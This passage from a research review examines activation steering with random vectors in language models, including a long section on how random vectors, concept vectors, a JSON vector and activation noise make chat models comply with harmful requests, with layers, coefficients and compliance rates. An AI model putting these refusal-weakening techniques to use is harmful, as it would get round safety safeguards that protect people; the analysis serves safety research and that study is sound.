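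They concluded that GPT-2-XL is somewhat resistant to random perturbation. The placement of the vector probably helped. "Anger" and "Calm" are two tokens long, so the matched random vector changed only two early tokens of the prompt. The other tokens kept their own activations, which already contained information from those two because the first 20 layers had run undisturbed. Adding a random vector of the same length at every token would be a much harder test.

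Over dozens of prompts, the random vector changed the next-token probabilities more than the anger vector did. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the anger vector has more targeted effects. A large total change can consist of many small shifts among words that would all fit, which a reader wouldn't notice, while a smaller change concentrated on insults is obvious. The result seems to conflict with Lee and Heimersheim's finding that isotropic vectors change GPT-2-small's output the least. Differences in the model, the layer or the number of tokens changed could explain this.

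Turner and colleagues also made a steering vector from random text by subtracting the activations for whitespace from those for "fdsajl; fs". At a length comparable to that of the shorter anger vector, it disrupted the model's writing. Later layers may respond more strongly to this vector's direction because it comes from real activations. The string also has more tokens than "Anger", so the vector probably changed more of the prompt.

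### Random directions that pass a test for visible effects

*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used many more random vectors. It studied how Gemma-3-4B-IT, a chat model with 34 layers, represents the character it is speaking as, which can be its default Assistant, a role such as a dog or a factory robot, or a figure in a story. The researchers steered the model with sparse autoencoder features and, as a control, with 50 isotropic random directions at each of layers 9, 17 and 22.

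The researchers added each vector to every token at twice a feature's peak activation. For the random directions, they used the peak of a randomly chosen real feature. They do not give the vectors' size relative to the activation norm. Peaks vary widely between features, so the random vectors differed in length as well as direction, and some may have had no visible effect only because they were short.

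For each vector, the model answered 12 prompts three times in each steering direction, producing 72 texts. Another language model, Qwen-3.7 Max, compared these with 36 unsteered texts, described the most coherent change it could find, and listed the texts that showed it. The 72 texts formed six groups of 12, one for each combination of prompt type and steering direction. A vector passed if, in at least two groups, at least 10 of the 12 texts showed the change.

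Of the 150 random directions, 86 passed (72% at layer 9, 60% at layer 17 and 40% at layer 22). The researchers sorted the effects of these 86 by hand and classed 65 as "indistinct", meaning that the vector did not have the same clear effect in at least four of the six groups. Eleven affected structure, such as paragraphing or grammar. Seven changed the tone, with labels such as "melancholic", "soft" and "grounded". Two introduced a concept ("Burdens" and "Simplification"), and one made the writing more literary. These counts are calculated from the published percentages.

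Among the real features that passed, only 21% to 26% were indistinct, depending on the layer, and 15% to 25% made the writing more literary. However, these features had also passed earlier filters for how often and in which contexts they were active, and the random directions had not. Some of the difference may therefore come from choosing features that track the speaker. Any such difference would also appear if these features were compared with a random sample of unfiltered features.

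None of the random directions made a role-played character offer help like an assistant, describe itself as an AI, or step aside for the Assistant, which were the effects that mattered most to the study. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a large enough push in just any direction does not produce these effects. But the effects are rare even among real features, occurring in 8 of 108 at layer 9, 5 of 225 at layer 17 and 2 of 196 at layer 22, so the evidence is much better for layer 9 than for the other two layers. If the random directions that passed had the same rates, the chance of seeing none would be 6% at layer 9, but 42% at layers 17 and 22 combined (own calculations).

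### Random vectors and a fixed score

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, adding random vectors to the activations of Gemma-2-9B-IT did not change its analogy score. The experiment added the vectors to every token at layer 18 of 42, at 0 to 2 times the length of the analogy vector. The score combines a judge model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of analogy quality, fluency and instruction following on 300 test prompts.

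The apparent conflict with Danilov and colleagues may come from the judges' different tasks. One judge looked for any consistent change and could describe it freely, while the other rated three properties chosen in advance. If a random vector makes an explanation more melancholic without harming its fluency or relevance, the first judge may report the change, but the second will probably give the same score. Averaging over several random vectors would also hide effects in opposite directions, and the paper does not give the number of vectors used.

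In Gemma-2 models, the analogy vector sharply lowered all three ratings when scaled to at least 1.5 times its natural length. Random vectors of the same length did not, so the drop depended on the analogy vector's direction, not just its length. But the paper does not give that length relative to the activations. If it is small, the random vectors may have been too short to push the activations off the activation plateau.

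### Random directions with a trained coefficient

In all these experiments, the researchers fixed the size of the push in advance. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* introduces a method, CLAS, in which the size depends on the current activation. At each layer, the method replaces an activation x with

x + (s·x + b)d

where d is a fixed steering direction of length 1. The vector s, called the sensing vector, and the number b are learned. If s·x + b is positive for one token and negative for the next, the method pushes the two tokens in opposite directions along d.

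Training uses only ten prompts with model answers. It adjusts s and b at every layer to make those answers more probable and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. So even when d is random, the method still relies on 32 × 4,097 = 131,104 trained numbers in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas ordinary steering tunes one.

The paper tests the method on 11 tasks in four models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the unsteered model, averaged over the four models, and leaves out the two tasks about refusal. The learned directions come from a probe trained on 200 labelled prompts, and the random ones come from a normal distribution.

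| Task | Learned direction, fixed size | Learned direction, trained size | Random direction, fixed size | Random direction, trained size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step maths | 18 | 52 | −2 | 50 |
| Code in C++ | 57 | 62 | 1 | 62 |
| True answers | 36 | 57 | 8 | 56 |
| Translation into Chinese and French | 26 | 47 | 2 | 56 |
| Avoiding repetition | 54 | 89 | 32 | 90 |
| Positive film reviews | 75 | 77 | 4 | 37 |
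| Ornate vocabulary | 75 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Personal summaries | 24 | 33 | −4 | 6 |
| Following instructions without a chat template | 19 | 22 | 1 | 2 |

Random directions with a trained coefficient did about as well as learned ones on the first five tasks and on one of the refusal tasks. A single-coordinate direction also worked well on these tasks. One arbitrary coordinate is unlikely to represent both C++ and translation into French, so the useful information must be in the sensing vectors.

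A random direction can be useful if the sensing vector sets the correct sign of the push based on the activation. If g is the gradient of the training loss at some token, a push of size α along d changes the loss by α g·d to first order. For a random d, the sign of g·d varies from token to token. Suppose g·d is +1 for one token and −1 for another. A fixed α changes the loss by +α and −α, which cancel. Using −0.5 for the first token and +0.5 for the second makes each push lower the loss by 0.5 (own derivation). A good concept vector depends less on the sensing vector, because g·d has the same sign for most tokens.

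Training alone does not explain the result. Learned directions with one trained, fixed coefficient per layer averaged 36% to 54% accuracy over the 11 tasks, depending on the model. Random directions with context-dependent coefficients averaged 47% to 72%, and did better in all four models.

The method worked less well on the ornate vocabulary task, where a random direction with a trained coefficient gained only 7 points, compared with 75 for a learned direction with a fixed one. This is possibly because the model can settle on C++ or French in its first few words and then continue from its own text, but has to choose rare words throughout an answer. The learned direction also contains information from 200 labelled prompts, while the random direction relies on the ten training examples.

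Random directions with a fixed coefficient did little on most tasks, but they raised scores by 32 points on avoiding repetition and 8 points on giving true answers. The prompts for these two tasks ask for the opposite, a repeated answer in one and a confident false answer in the other. A push that makes the model worse at following instructions could raise both scores without representing truth or brevity. The researchers also tried 20 coefficients and kept the one that scored best on the training prompts, which makes such an effect easier to find.

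The method steers at every layer, so two sets of directions with the same length at each layer can still differ in total push. If the random directions are drawn independently for each layer, 32 pushes of length α add up to about √32 α = 5.7α. If a learned direction is nearly the same at every layer, the total approaches 32α (own calculation, ignoring what the layers themselves add). This difference could make a random control look weaker than it should. It probably does not explain the failures here, since the single-coordinate direction is identical at every layer and also did poorly with a fixed coefficient.

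### Three random controls with different results

*GEMS* (Deng, 2026) reports separate results for each random control. The method steers with three concept vectors at once. It makes them orthogonal and mixes them into the attention output at layers 9 to 20 of Qwen3.5-4B, without changing that output's norm. The strengths were 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04. If these are the weights in Deng's formula, the vectors together rotate the attention output by about 9 degrees where steering is strongest (own calculation).

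Deng tested whether each concept still affected word choice when all three vectors were active. For each concept vector, Deng found the 50 tokens it promoted most when used alone, then measured the share of 50 test prompts in which these tokens became more probable under the combined push. The share ranged from 58% to 88% across six concepts, with a mean of 77%. Random vectors of the same length, drawn with three different seeds, gave 10% to 76%, with a mean of 48%. These shares don't measure how much the probability changed. For one concept with a share of 88%, the average probability fell slightly.

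Individual results for the random vectors varied widely around the mean of 48%. The probability of words associated with utilitarian ethics rose in 35 of 50 prompts with the first seed, 38 with the second and 5 with the third. The real utilitarian vector raised it in 44. Its effect seems enormous when compared with the third seed alone, but the difference from the second is small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.12, own calculation). For two of the six concepts, empathy and minimalism, one of the three random controls scored higher than the real vector.

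If random vectors had no consistent effect on these words, each prompt would be like a coin toss, and the 18 results (three seeds for six concepts) would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points instead of the actual 18 or so. A two-sided binomial test finds that 6 of the 18 differ significantly from 50% (own calculations), compared with about one expected by chance. Deng reports only 4, leaving a result of 9 out of 50 unmarked. Some random vectors therefore have a repeatable effect on particular words across many prompts, and these effects cancel only when averaged over vectors.

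### How many random vectors does a control need?

Suppose random vectors change a score by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16 points between vectors, which is roughly the spread in Deng's results after subtracting the coin-toss variation. Suppose also that a concept vector raises the score by 20 points. The concept vector's advantage seems to be 32 points if the researcher's only random control lowers the score by 12, but only 4 points if that control raises it by 16. Either control would be an ordinary draw, within one standard deviation of the mean.

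Testing one random vector on more prompts measures that vector's effect more precisely, but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the average effect of random vectors. With n vectors, that uncertainty is 16/√n points, which is 16 for one vector, about 9 for three and about 5 for ten.

A concept vector can also be compared with random vectors by rank, which requires no standard deviation. If it is no different from a random vector, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with n of them, so its chance of coming first is 1/(n + 1). That chance is 50% with one random vector and 5% with 19.

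Researchers often want to show that random vectors never produce some behaviour. If a share q of random vectors produces it, the chance that none of n draws does is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives the largest share still compatible with seeing no cases in n draws.

| Random vectors | Chance that an ordinary vector beats them all | Largest share that could have the effect if none of them shows it |
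|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% |
| 3 | 25% | 63% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 50 | 2% | 6% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

The table shows our own calculations, with 95% confidence in the last column. If one random vector has no effect, nearly all the others could still have one. Testing 50 random vectors per layer, as in the study of Gemma-3-4B-IT, is enough to rule out common effects but not rare ones.

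These numbers are valid only if the researcher draws the vectors independently and reports all of them. The unit of evidence must also be the vector, which is easy to get wrong. In another experiment, Danilov and colleagues measured how far certain features move the model from its Assistant toward a role-played character, using 40 randomly chosen sparse autoencoder features as the control. They first estimated the expected shift from each feature's cosine with the Assistant–character direction, then counted only the remainder. This control is stricter than isotropic vectors because it tests whether the chosen features do more than other features.

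At the layer where each chosen feature had its largest effect, the shift was 1.0 to 3.7 standard deviations of the random features' shifts. The p-values were mostly below one in a million, but they come from a test across 40 prompts, so a low value means that a feature's effect is consistent from prompt to prompt, which can also be true of a random feature. About one random feature in six should shift the model at least as far as the weakest chosen feature, and in the same direction (own calculation, assuming a normal distribution).

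### Meaning, general disturbance or the judge

A random vector can appear to have an effect even if its direction represents nothing. The vector may have disturbed the model as any vector of that length would, or the judge may have found a pattern in ordinary variation between texts.

Steering in both directions helps to separate a general disturbance from a directional effect. Let E(α) be the change in a score when the researcher adds αv. It can be split into two parts:

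directional part = (E(α) − E(−α))/2

general part = (E(α) + E(−α))/2

Reversing the push reverses the directional part of the effect but leaves the general part unchanged. Shrinkage through normalisation belongs to the general part if v is orthogonal to the activation, because it is then the same for v and −v. Jung and colleagues measured changes of +17 and −24 points in their story experiment, which gives a directional part of 20.5 points and a general drop of 3.5 points (own calculation). The same calculation for several random vectors would show how much of the drop with their random control was a general disturbance.

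In *From Geometry to Behavior*, subtracting the analogy vector from prompts that naturally elicit analogies lowered the rating for analogy quality from 3.22 to 2.41. That drop alone could be general damage, but adding the vector raised the rating, and the two results together are good evidence for a directional effect.

A judge that reports effects too readily is harder to rule out in the experiment with 150 random directions. Two people checked the judge's labels on 191 texts. When the judge labeled a text as showing an effect, the first person agreed 90% of the time, and the two people agreed with each other on 93% of the texts. But both saw the judge's description of the effect before they decided, and all the texts came from steering with real features. The check shows that the judge applies its own descriptions accurately, but, as Danilov and colleagues point out, it does not show that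 an effect is specific to one feature.

A vague description can also pass the test by luck. If "more atmospheric" fitted half of all texts, it would reach 10 out of 12 in at least two groups only 0.5% of the time, but if it fitted 70%, it would do so 47% of the time (own calculations, treating the texts as independent). The comparison with unsteered texts should rule out many such cases, but the judge can choose among many possible descriptions after seeing all the texts. Giving the judge a second batch of unsteered texts labelled as steered would test this directly, and the share that passes would be the judge's false positive rate.

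A researcher could test the seven random directions that seemed to change the tone by steering with them on new prompts and asking a judge who doesn't know which texts are steered to pick out the melancholic ones. If the judge picks the texts steered with a particular vector, that vector has a specific effect on tone. It still may not be a "melancholy" feature of the model, because many small overlaps with other features could add up to the same impression.

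An activation's component along a random direction can carry information about the text even when steering in that direction has no effect on the output. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* tested whether a classifier could recognise the task from the component along a single direction, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With random directions, the classifier was right 66% to 68% of the time on average over all layers, and 87% to 95% of the time at the best layer. With learned directions, it averaged 93% to 97%. The two kinds of prompt often differed in their whole template, so their activations probably differ a little along almost any direction. A classifier's ability to recognise a property from a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents that property.

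Experiments on introspection also need to separate the effect of a vector's meaning from the effect of disturbing the model. Researchers at Anthropic have added concept vectors to a model's activations and asked the model whether it notices an injected thought. A "yes" could be a response to any large disturbance, or the push could make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Random vectors of the same length test the first possibility, and unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no" test the second. If the model also names the injected concept, a general disturbance is a much less likely explanation. However, the vector might still have produced the name through ordinary steering, by making that word more probable. Random vectors cannot rule this out because they have no concept for the model to name.

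## What random steering does to refusals

Chat models refuse clearly harmful requests almost every time, so even rare effects of random steering are visible in their refusals. Korznikov and colleagues steered open chat models with random vectors as they responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test covering ten categories such as fraud and malware. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. With steering, average compliance rose to 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, according to the paper's February 2026 revision. The vectors barely affected Llama's general ability, lowering its MMLU score by less than 1%.

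### The experiment

The researchers drew 1,000 isotropic random vectors for each model and tried each on all 100 requests. They added the vector to the middle-layer activations of every token in the prompt and answer, except special tokens such as the start-of-text token. The steering coefficient was 0.75 for Llama and 0.5 for Qwen. If the average activation norm used to scale the vectors includes start tokens with massive activations, the added vectors were larger relative to ordinary tokens' activations than the coefficients suggest.

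Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each answer was harmful. It was instructed to count incoherent, repetitive and irrelevant answers as safe, so the compliance rate should not include them. People checked 100 answers that the judge had called harmful, one for each request, and disagreed with the judge on 6. This suggests few false alarms, but it doesn't show how many harmful answers the judge missed.

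A baseline compliance rate of 0% doesn't show how close the models were to complying. They always chose the most probable next token, so a refusal that was only slightly more likely than an answer counts the same as a near-certain one. Compliance also can't fall below zero, so it would rise even if random vectors strengthened refusals as often as they weakened them. The result therefore shows that random vectors can break refusals, but not that they weaken them on average.

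In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors broke the refusal of at least five requests, and in Qwen 313 did. Counts this high can occur even if no vector is especially dangerous. If every vector had the same chance of breaking each refusal, equal to the model's average (4.6% in Llama and 3.8% in Qwen), 49% of vectors would reach five by luck in Llama and 33% in Qwen (own calculations, assuming that the averages and the counts come from the same runs). Qwen's actual share, 31%, is close to this estimate. Llama's 39% is clearly below 49%, which suggests that its vectors differed in effectiveness, with a minority accounting for a large share of the failures.

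The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder and found a comparable risk. In the revised text, 353 of these features affected at least five requests, though one figure caption still has 668, the number from the first version. The difference between 353 features and 387 random vectors could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12, own calculation), although the layers were different. Some of the most effective features had harmless labels such as "brand identity". Since random vectors had similar effects, this need not mean that branding and refusal are linked.

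The choice of direction still affects how often a model complies. A co-author reports that steering Llama-3.1-8B with difference-in-means vectors for languages gave compliance rates from 0.9% for Arabic to 12.4% for Russian, and suspects that the order of the languages is specific to this model.

### Why the headline numbers fell

The first version of the paper, from 2025, gave a range of 2–27% for random steering, while the revision gives 1–13%. The main experiments used different settings:

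| | First version | February 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Llama model | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Layer for random steering | One third of the way up | Halfway up |
| Steering coefficient, Llama | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Steering coefficient, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Average compliance, Llama | 17% | 4.6% |
| Average compliance, Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 3.8% |

The rates most likely fell because the new pushes are about a third as long. The change of Llama model cannot fully explain this, because Qwen's rate also fell with the same model. The layer changed along with the strength, so how much each contributed is unknown. The shorter pushes make the revised result more relevant to ordinary steering. At a coefficient of 0.75, normalisation shrinks the original content by about 20%, compared with 55% at a coefficient of 2 (own calculations).

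The 27% was Llama-3-8B's rate for malware and hacking requests, the category with the most failures, rather than an average. In the same model, random vectors broke 8% of refusals for sexual content and 6% for expert advice.

The first version also varied the steering strength and layer for a single request, with 1,000 vectors per setting. Compliance in Falcon3-7B peaked at 4%, with a coefficient of 1. Llama-3-8B needed a coefficient of 2 to reach 8%. Stronger steering did not always raise the rate, because it made more answers incoherent and the judge counted those as safe. A low rate can therefore mean either that the model kept refusing or that its answers were incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, steering raised compliance most at layer 15 of 32 and much less in late layers.

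### Overlap with the refusal direction

One of Korznikov's co-authors gives two arguments against the simplest explanation, which is that some random vectors happen to point partly against the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. First, a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has less than a 0.1% chance of landing near any given direction, yet 387 of 1,000 vectors affected at least five requests. Second, a vector that suppressed refusal in general should work on most requests, but these worked on only a few.

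The argument that random vectors rarely point near the refusal direction depends on what counts as "near". The chance is below 0.1% if "near" means a cosine above about 0.05, but a smaller cosine could be enough to break a refusal if the push is long. With a coefficient of 0.75, a random vector typically shifts the activation along the refusal direction by 0.75/64, or 1.2% of the activation's length. For 4.6% of vectors to break a refusal this way, a shift of about 2% would have to be enough (own calculations).

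Whether 2% is enough depends on how far apart harmful and harmless activations are along the refusal direction. Assuming a refusal fails once the activation is halfway to the harmless average, overlap could explain the whole result if the two averages are 4% of the activation's length apart. Under isotropy, this gap would be 2.6 natural standard deviations, which is not implausibly small. If the averages are 20% apart, a random vector would need to cause a shift 8.5 times as large as the typical one, which practically never happens (own calculations). Measuring the gap in each model would show whether such a small cosine matters.

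The argument from generalisation is stronger. If all refusals depended on one shared direction, any vector that broke a firm refusal would also break the weaker ones. But Korznikov and colleagues found that a vector that worked on a request from one category was hardly more likely than average to work on a request from another. Suppose that a random push has a normally distributed effect on each refusal and breaks 4.6% of them. If its effects on two requests had a correlation of 0.3, breaking one refusal would raise the chance of breaking the other to 14%, compared with 7% for a correlation of 0.1 (own calculations). Their result is closer to the second case, which suggests that random vectors break different refusals for largely unrelated reasons.

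The paper also reports direct measurements of overlap with the refusal direction, but only for the 30 sparse autoencoder features that broke the most refusals, not for random vectors. The cosines were close to zero. Of the seven values given in the paper, four are positive and three negative. The mixed signs are better evidence against overlap as the explanation than the small values are, because overlap can explain the broken refusals only if the features all point the same way along the refusal direction.

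### Evidence from concept vectors

Overlap with the refusal direction matters more in experiments with concept vectors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six chat models toward traits such as self-awareness, openness and sycophancy. They measured how often the models complied with harmful requests, with and without simple additions to the prompt meant to undermine refusals. With one kind of addition, the cosine between a concept vector and the refusal direction correlated with the vector's effect on compliance at between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no such relation. In the five models, vectors that pointed against the refusal direction raised compliance, and vectors that pointed along it lowered compliance. The evidence comes from few vectors, only about nine judging by the statistics for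 Qwen2.5-3B (own calculation).

To test whether the overlap caused the effect, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from each concept vector before steering. In the five larger models, this shrank the average change in compliance by only 15% to 25%, though it should have eliminated the change if overlap were the whole explanation. They suggest that refusal may involve more than one direction, or that later layers may recreate the removed component. The cosine may also have mostly correlated with something else that the harmful concept vectors shared.

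Their results suggest that random vectors have a small effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, an increase of 1 in the cosine was associated with a drop in compliance of about 125 percentage points per unit of steering strength. A random vector typically has a cosine of about 0.017 in that model, so one as long as their concept vectors would change compliance by about 2 points. The same calculation gives 0.6 points for Llama-2-7B (own calculations). A longer random vector would have a larger effect.

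A random vector would overlap more with several refusal directions than with one, but the overlap would still be small. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions fail to capture refusal in general contexts, as opposed to refusals triggered by safety training. A random vector's combined component along five perpendicular directions is typically √5 times its component along one. At a coefficient of 0.75, this combined component is only 2.6% of the activation's length (own calculation).

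In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) searched for a better direction to remove. For each concept vector, they trained a direction whose removal was meant to restore refusals of harmful requests without weakening the intended effect or making the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows average compliance with harmful requests across three traits and seven test settings, most of which included an attempt to get around refusals.

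| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Concept vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Concept vector without the standard refusal direction | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Concept vector without the trained direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The harm to refusals can largely be separated from the concept, but mostly not along the standard refusal direction. However, the trained direction may not have caused the harm. The training also rewarded refusals beyond the normal level, and both Qwen models ended up complying less than they did without steering. Removing the trained direction therefore turned the concept vector into one that strengthens refusals, which could compensate for damage from another source.

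Reversing a vector that weakens refusals also tests whether it does so because it points against the refusal direction. If it does, the reversed vector should strengthen refusals. Li and Kasneci mostly saw this pattern in the Qwen models, but in Llama-3.1-8B both signs could weaken refusals. For requests reworded by one automated method, positive steering raised Llama's compliance by 14.3 points and negative steering raised it by 12.7 points. By the formula from the previous section, the directional part is 0.8 points and the general part is 13.5 points (own calculation).

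These figures are averages over three traits, though. The average could rise for both signs without a general effect if positive steering weakened refusals for one trait and negative steering weakened them for another. Llama's low baseline would leave little room for the opposite changes to lower the average. Results for each trait, or for random vectors with both signs, would show whether the effect is general.

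### Steering for compliance or JSON

Steering for ordinary product goals can also weaken refusals. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless data to build one vector that made models more willing to answer and another that made them write in JSON, a standard data format. On 400 harmful requests, the willingness vector raised compliance in Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, and the JSON vector raised it in Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%.

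The willingness vector's result is unsurprising, because the researchers made it by contrasting refusals with helpful replies to harmless instructions and then steered away from refusal. The JSON vector is closer to a random one because its purpose is unrelated to safety. But the main experiments do not include random vectors of the same length, so the rise to 11.5% could come from the JSON direction itself or from a push of that size in any direction. The random-steering results make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

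Xiong and colleagues offer two related explanations, one of which is that steering changes the first few words of a response. Models that refuse usually do so at once, and after a different opening they tend to continue with an answer. Consistent with this, steering changed the next-token probabilities most at the beginning of a response. A JSON vector could have this effect by making an opening bracket more likely than an apology. A random vector could change the opening differently for each request, which would fit the finding that vectors generalise poorly from one request to another.

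Their other explanation is that steering makes the model represent harmful requests as harmless. A large enough push against the model's measuring direction for harmfulness would then prevent the refusal. In a two-dimensional map of activations at layer 30, about 60% of harmful requests moved to the harmless side under either vector. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the mapping method, t-SNE, distorts distances, and layer 30 is so late that the move may be a result of the model's shift from refusing to answering, not the cause.

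When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a "brand identity" feature from a sparse autoencoder, the model sometimes began with a disclaimer or presented the content as fiction, then complied with the harmful request. In those cases, it apparently still detected the harm, and steering seems to have interfered with the step from detecting harm to refusing. Random vectors may act differently from this feature.

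### Middle layers and a weaker signal

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that steering works best in the middle layers because those layers form abstract concepts and determine whether the model refuses. If so, a random vector can disturb the calculation that later produces the refusal, even if it doesn't overlap with the refusal direction at the layer where it is added.

The peak at layer 15 fits this account, but it isn't specific to refusals. In the experiment by Danilov and colleagues, random vectors also had fewer visible effects on ordinary text at later layers. A push near the end of a model passes through fewer layers that could amplify it, whatever behaviour the researchers measure. The evidence would be better if random vectors broke refusals at different layers from those where they change, for example, the language or tone of an answer.

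Steering could also weaken the signal for refusal in general, because normalisation shrinks the original activation, including any sign that the request is harmful. This shrinkage cannot be the whole explanation, because it is nearly the same for all random vectors of equal length. If it alone determined the outcome, almost all vectors or almost none would make the model answer a given request. In the test with a single request, at most 8% of the vectors worked in Llama-3-8B.

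The two accounts explain the failures better together. Shrinkage could bring many refusals closer to failing, and the random direction could determine which of them fail. Requests are worded differently, and the model may reach a refusal through somewhat different steps for each one, so a vector that disrupts one refusal may leave the next intact. This would explain why many vectors cause failures but generalise poorly across requests. Overlap with a single direction does not explain that pattern. Nobody has yet confirmed this combined explanation by tracing the failures through the layers.

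### Noise in activations

Refusals can also fail without a fixed steering vector. In *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied methods that speed up models by calculating activations less exactly. One method sets the smallest activations to zero. When it zeroed a quarter of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with 520 harmful requests rose from 0.2% to 28.9%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 8.05 to 8.09.

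The researchers then imitated such errors by adding random noise inside the MLP steps of ten chat models. The table shows five of them, with noise added to the MLP input at the level that gave the highest compliance.

| Model | Compliance without noise | Compliance with noise | Perplexity without noise | Perplexity with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 56.7% | 7.84 | 7.91 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 37.5% | 5.74 | 5.81 |
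| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 73.2% | 6.13 | 6.40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.2% | 69.2% | 8.05 | 14.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 82.6% | 6.71 | 24.79 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose their safety before their usefulness. The first three rows support this well. For Llama-3.1-8B, though, the paper describes the loss of usefulness as almost zero, which is hard to reconcile with a perplexity that nearly doubled. With even more noise, compliance fell again as the models began to produce nonsense, much as it did with very long steering vectors.

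These rates are far above the 4.6% for random steering, but the experiments used different requests and judges, and the noise affected many layers at once. A fixed steering vector also pushes every token the same way, so its effect along any direction accumulates, while the independent errors from noise partly cancel. This makes accidental overlap with one refusal direction a less likely explanation for the noise results and supports the idea that refusals are sensitive to disturbance in general.

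The noise did the most damage in roughly the first four to seven layers, depending on the model, and almost none in late layers, whereas the effect of steering peaked in the middle layers. The difference may be partly because errors from early MLP steps can grow as they pass through the rest of the model. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, noise also made the activations for harmful requests less alike, lowering their average cosine similarity from 0.52 to 0.40. In a two-dimensional projection, these activations mixed with those for harmless requests, but as with the t-SNE map, the two groups may have stayed separate in other dimensions.

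If the weakness comes from safety training that used only undisturbed activations, adding noise during that training should help. Zhang and colleagues propose a method, QuadA, that adds noise to the sensitive early layers while the model learns to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. They report that models trained this way kept refusing under several kinds of approximation. It is less clear whether the protection extends to random steering, because training with errors that partly cancel may not prepare a model for a vector that pushes every token in the same direction.

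## How unlearning toward a random vector works

RMU trains the model to produce a long random vector when it processes text on an unwanted topic, whereas in steering, researchers add the random vector themselves.

### The algorithm

RMU needs a forget set, a retain set and a frozen copy of the original model. The steps are:

1. Draw each entry of a vector u uniformly from between 0 and 1 (which gives all such vectors a large shared component) and rescale u to length 1. It stays the same throughout training.
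2. Choose a layer ℓ, a target length c and a weight α for the retain loss.
3. Run some forget texts through the model. The forget loss is the average squared distance between their activations at layer ℓ and the target c·u.
4. Run some retain texts through both the model and the frozen copy. The retain loss is the average squared distance between the two sets of activations at layer ℓ.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the total loss, then return to step 3 with new texts.

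The total loss is

L = E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

where h gives the activation in the model under training, h₀ gives it in the frozen copy, and x_f and x_r are tokens from the forget and retain sets.

*The WMDP Benchmark* changes only the MLP weights in layers ℓ − 2, ℓ − 1 and ℓ, on the view that MLPs store knowledge. Its forget sets are biology papers and passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, and its retain set is Wikipedia text. It uses these settings:

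| Model | Layer ℓ | Target length c | Retain weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7 | 6.5 | 1,200 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Yi-34B | 15 | 300 | 350 |

With α = 1,200, shifting the activations of retain texts by 3% of c adds as much to the loss as missing the forget target by c (own calculation). Training therefore has to make the model add the vector on some topics and not on others.

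### Length or direction?

The random target replaced one with a meaning. The first version of the method, CUT, pushed activations along the difference between prompts such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism". According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, further ablations then showed that CUT worked because it made activations longer, and not because of the direction. The paper gives no figures for these ablations. It reports that random vectors of the same length did equally well, and the published scores for Yi-34B agree:

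| | Before CUT | After CUT | Before RMU | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 76.3% | 30.9% | 75.3% | 30.7% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity | 45.8% | 29.2% | 49.7% | 29.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.9% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 70.6% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench score) | 7.65 | 7.11 | 7.65 | 7.59 |

Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. The random target was at least as good as the meaningful one on every test, so unlearning of this kind doesn't need a direction that represents ignorance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the starting scores differ and CUT's target was the original activation plus a vector, while RMU's target didn't include the original activation.

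Other evidence confirms that length matters. In Yi-34B, activations on hazardous text became much longer after about 200 training steps, while those on related harmless text stayed about the same length. In their 2024 analysis of RMU, Dang and colleagues tried different values of c on Zephyr-7B. A larger c further lowered accuracy on hazardous questions, but it also considerably lowered MMLU scores.

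A way of splitting the forget loss helps to explain why the direction might not matter. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, write it, up to a constant factor, as

(1/m) Σ‖zⱼ − c·u‖² = ‖z̄ − c·u‖² + (1/m) Σ‖zⱼ − z̄‖²

where z₁ to zₘ are the activations of the forget tokens and z̄ is their average. The first term moves the average to the target. The second pulls the activations together until they are all the same, and u does not appear in it. One of their examples is a model that should forget that a man's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If the activations for both parents become identical, later layers have to give the same answer for both, whatever the direction of u.

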